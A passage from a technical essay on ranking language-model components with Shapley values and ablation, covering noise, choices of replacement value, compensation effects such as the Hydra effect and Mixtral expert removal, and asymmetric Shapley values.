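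One remedy for lex-cel is to group scores into classes wider than the noise, for example two percentage points. This restores the ties in the example and puts k last again. But the result depends on where the boundaries fall, since 73.9% and 74.1% may land in different classes. Treating any two scores within two points of each other as tied would not give a consistent ranking of coalitions, because 70% would tie with 71.5%, and 71.5% with 73%, but 70% would not tie with 73%.

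A safer check is to resample the test questions, recompute the ranking each time, and report only the pairs whose order rarely changes. This needs no new ablation runs if the researcher has saved the model's answer to each question.

### Replacement values and unnatural states

The axioms take v as given, but v depends on the ablation method as well as the model. Suppose a head always outputs the same vector and later layers depend on it. Zero ablation removes the vector and damages the model, so the head may rank near the top. Mean ablation replaces the vector with itself, so the head is a null player and scores 0. Both could be exact Shapley rankings, with no coalition missing, and the axioms would give no reason to prefer either.

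Kumar and colleagues, writing about input features, call the choice between two kinds of value function a catch-22. An interventional value function replaces the missing features without regard to the ones that remain, which can produce impossible inputs. In their example, a model has three features, and the third is the product of the first two. Replacing only the third almost always breaks that relation, so the score depends on how the model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data.

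They cite an attack by Slack and colleagues, who exploited this by building models that discriminate illegally on real data but behave differently on the unnatural inputs that Kernel SHAP generates. The explanations therefore make the models look fair.

A conditional value function instead fills in values that are plausible given the remaining features. This avoids impossible inputs, but it requires modelling how the features vary together for each of the $2^n$ coalitions. It can also give credit to a feature the model never uses, because that feature helps predict one the model does use. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* makes a similar point about scores based on predictive performance: a feature is certain to score zero only if it is independent of the target and of every other feature.

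The usual ablation methods are interventional, so they avoid the second problem. If nothing downstream uses a head's output, ablating the head changes nothing and it scores 0, however closely its output tracks that of an important head. But these methods are fully subject to the first problem. Even resample ablation combines a real output of the head with outputs from the current input that may never occur alongside it.

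A model's state becomes more unusual as more heads are ablated. The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so in a comparison of two GPT-2 small heads, about half of the weight goes to models with at most half of the other heads intact. *Feature Importance* questions why the axioms should refer to all submodels.

Researchers can keep the model's states more natural by running only coalitions close to the intact model, as COAR does when it ablates 5% of the components. But this design may miss a function whose backups are all still on. I don't see a way to avoid this trade-off, because detecting redundancy requires removing several parts at once.

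Researchers can handle the choice of replacement method by treating each method as a separate task and keeping only the comparisons on which all methods agree, as in Pareto-extension lex-cel. They can instead average v over the methods, which by additivity gives each component the average of its Shapley values. But the average can hide a disagreement between methods as large as the one over the constant head.

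### When other components compensate

*The Hydra Effect* reported in 2023 that ablating one attention layer of a language model can cause another layer to compensate, even if the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. A single ablation then measures only the loss left after this compensation, and that loss can be much smaller than the layer's normal contribution.

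More recent results from Mixtral suggest that compensation can also be built into the architecture. When Dixit and colleagues removed the experts that ranked lowest on arithmetic, accuracy on school maths problems changed as follows:

| Experts removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The lowest-ranked one | slight rise |
| The lowest five | average fall of 4% |
| The lowest 70 | fall of 14% |

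They suggest that removing 70 experts did so little damage because those experts were redundant, or because the network redistributed tasks among the remaining ones. v rose after the first removal, and they suspect that the router sometimes sends tokens to an unsuitable expert. Because this rise means that v isn't monotone here, the shortcut that gives the lex-cel ranking from single ablations isn't guaranteed to work for this model.

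The five lowest-ranked also account for more than a quarter of the loss from removing all 70, although they should matter least. This could be due to noise, an error in the ranking, or a mismatch between tasks, since the ranking came from arithmetic with large numbers and the test used word problems.

Compensation also raises a problem that more ablation runs can't solve. Suppose that in the three-component example, component 2 does a job in the intact model, and component 3 does it only when 2 is missing. Every v(S) is the same as before, so 2 and 3 are still interchangeable and must tie under the symmetry axiom. But a researcher studying how the intact model works would want 2 ranked above 3.

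Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues that gives up symmetry for this kind of reason. It averages the gains only over orders that put causes before their effects. If component 2 is in an earlier layer than component 3, the allowed orders are those in which 2 comes before 3:

| Order | Gain of 1 | Gain of 2 | Gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
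| 2, 3, 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The backup gets nothing, and the ranking is 2, 1, 3. This order also gives the best set at every size, with {2} scoring 7 and {1, 2} scoring 10.

For input features, Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the result depends so much on prior causal knowledge. In a transformer, the order of the layers is known, but heads in the same layer run in parallel, which leaves their order open. If the intact model relies on the later of two redundant heads, this method still gives all the credit to the earlier one. The values v(S) don't contain information about which head the model relies on, so a researcher has to look at what the heads do in the intact model.
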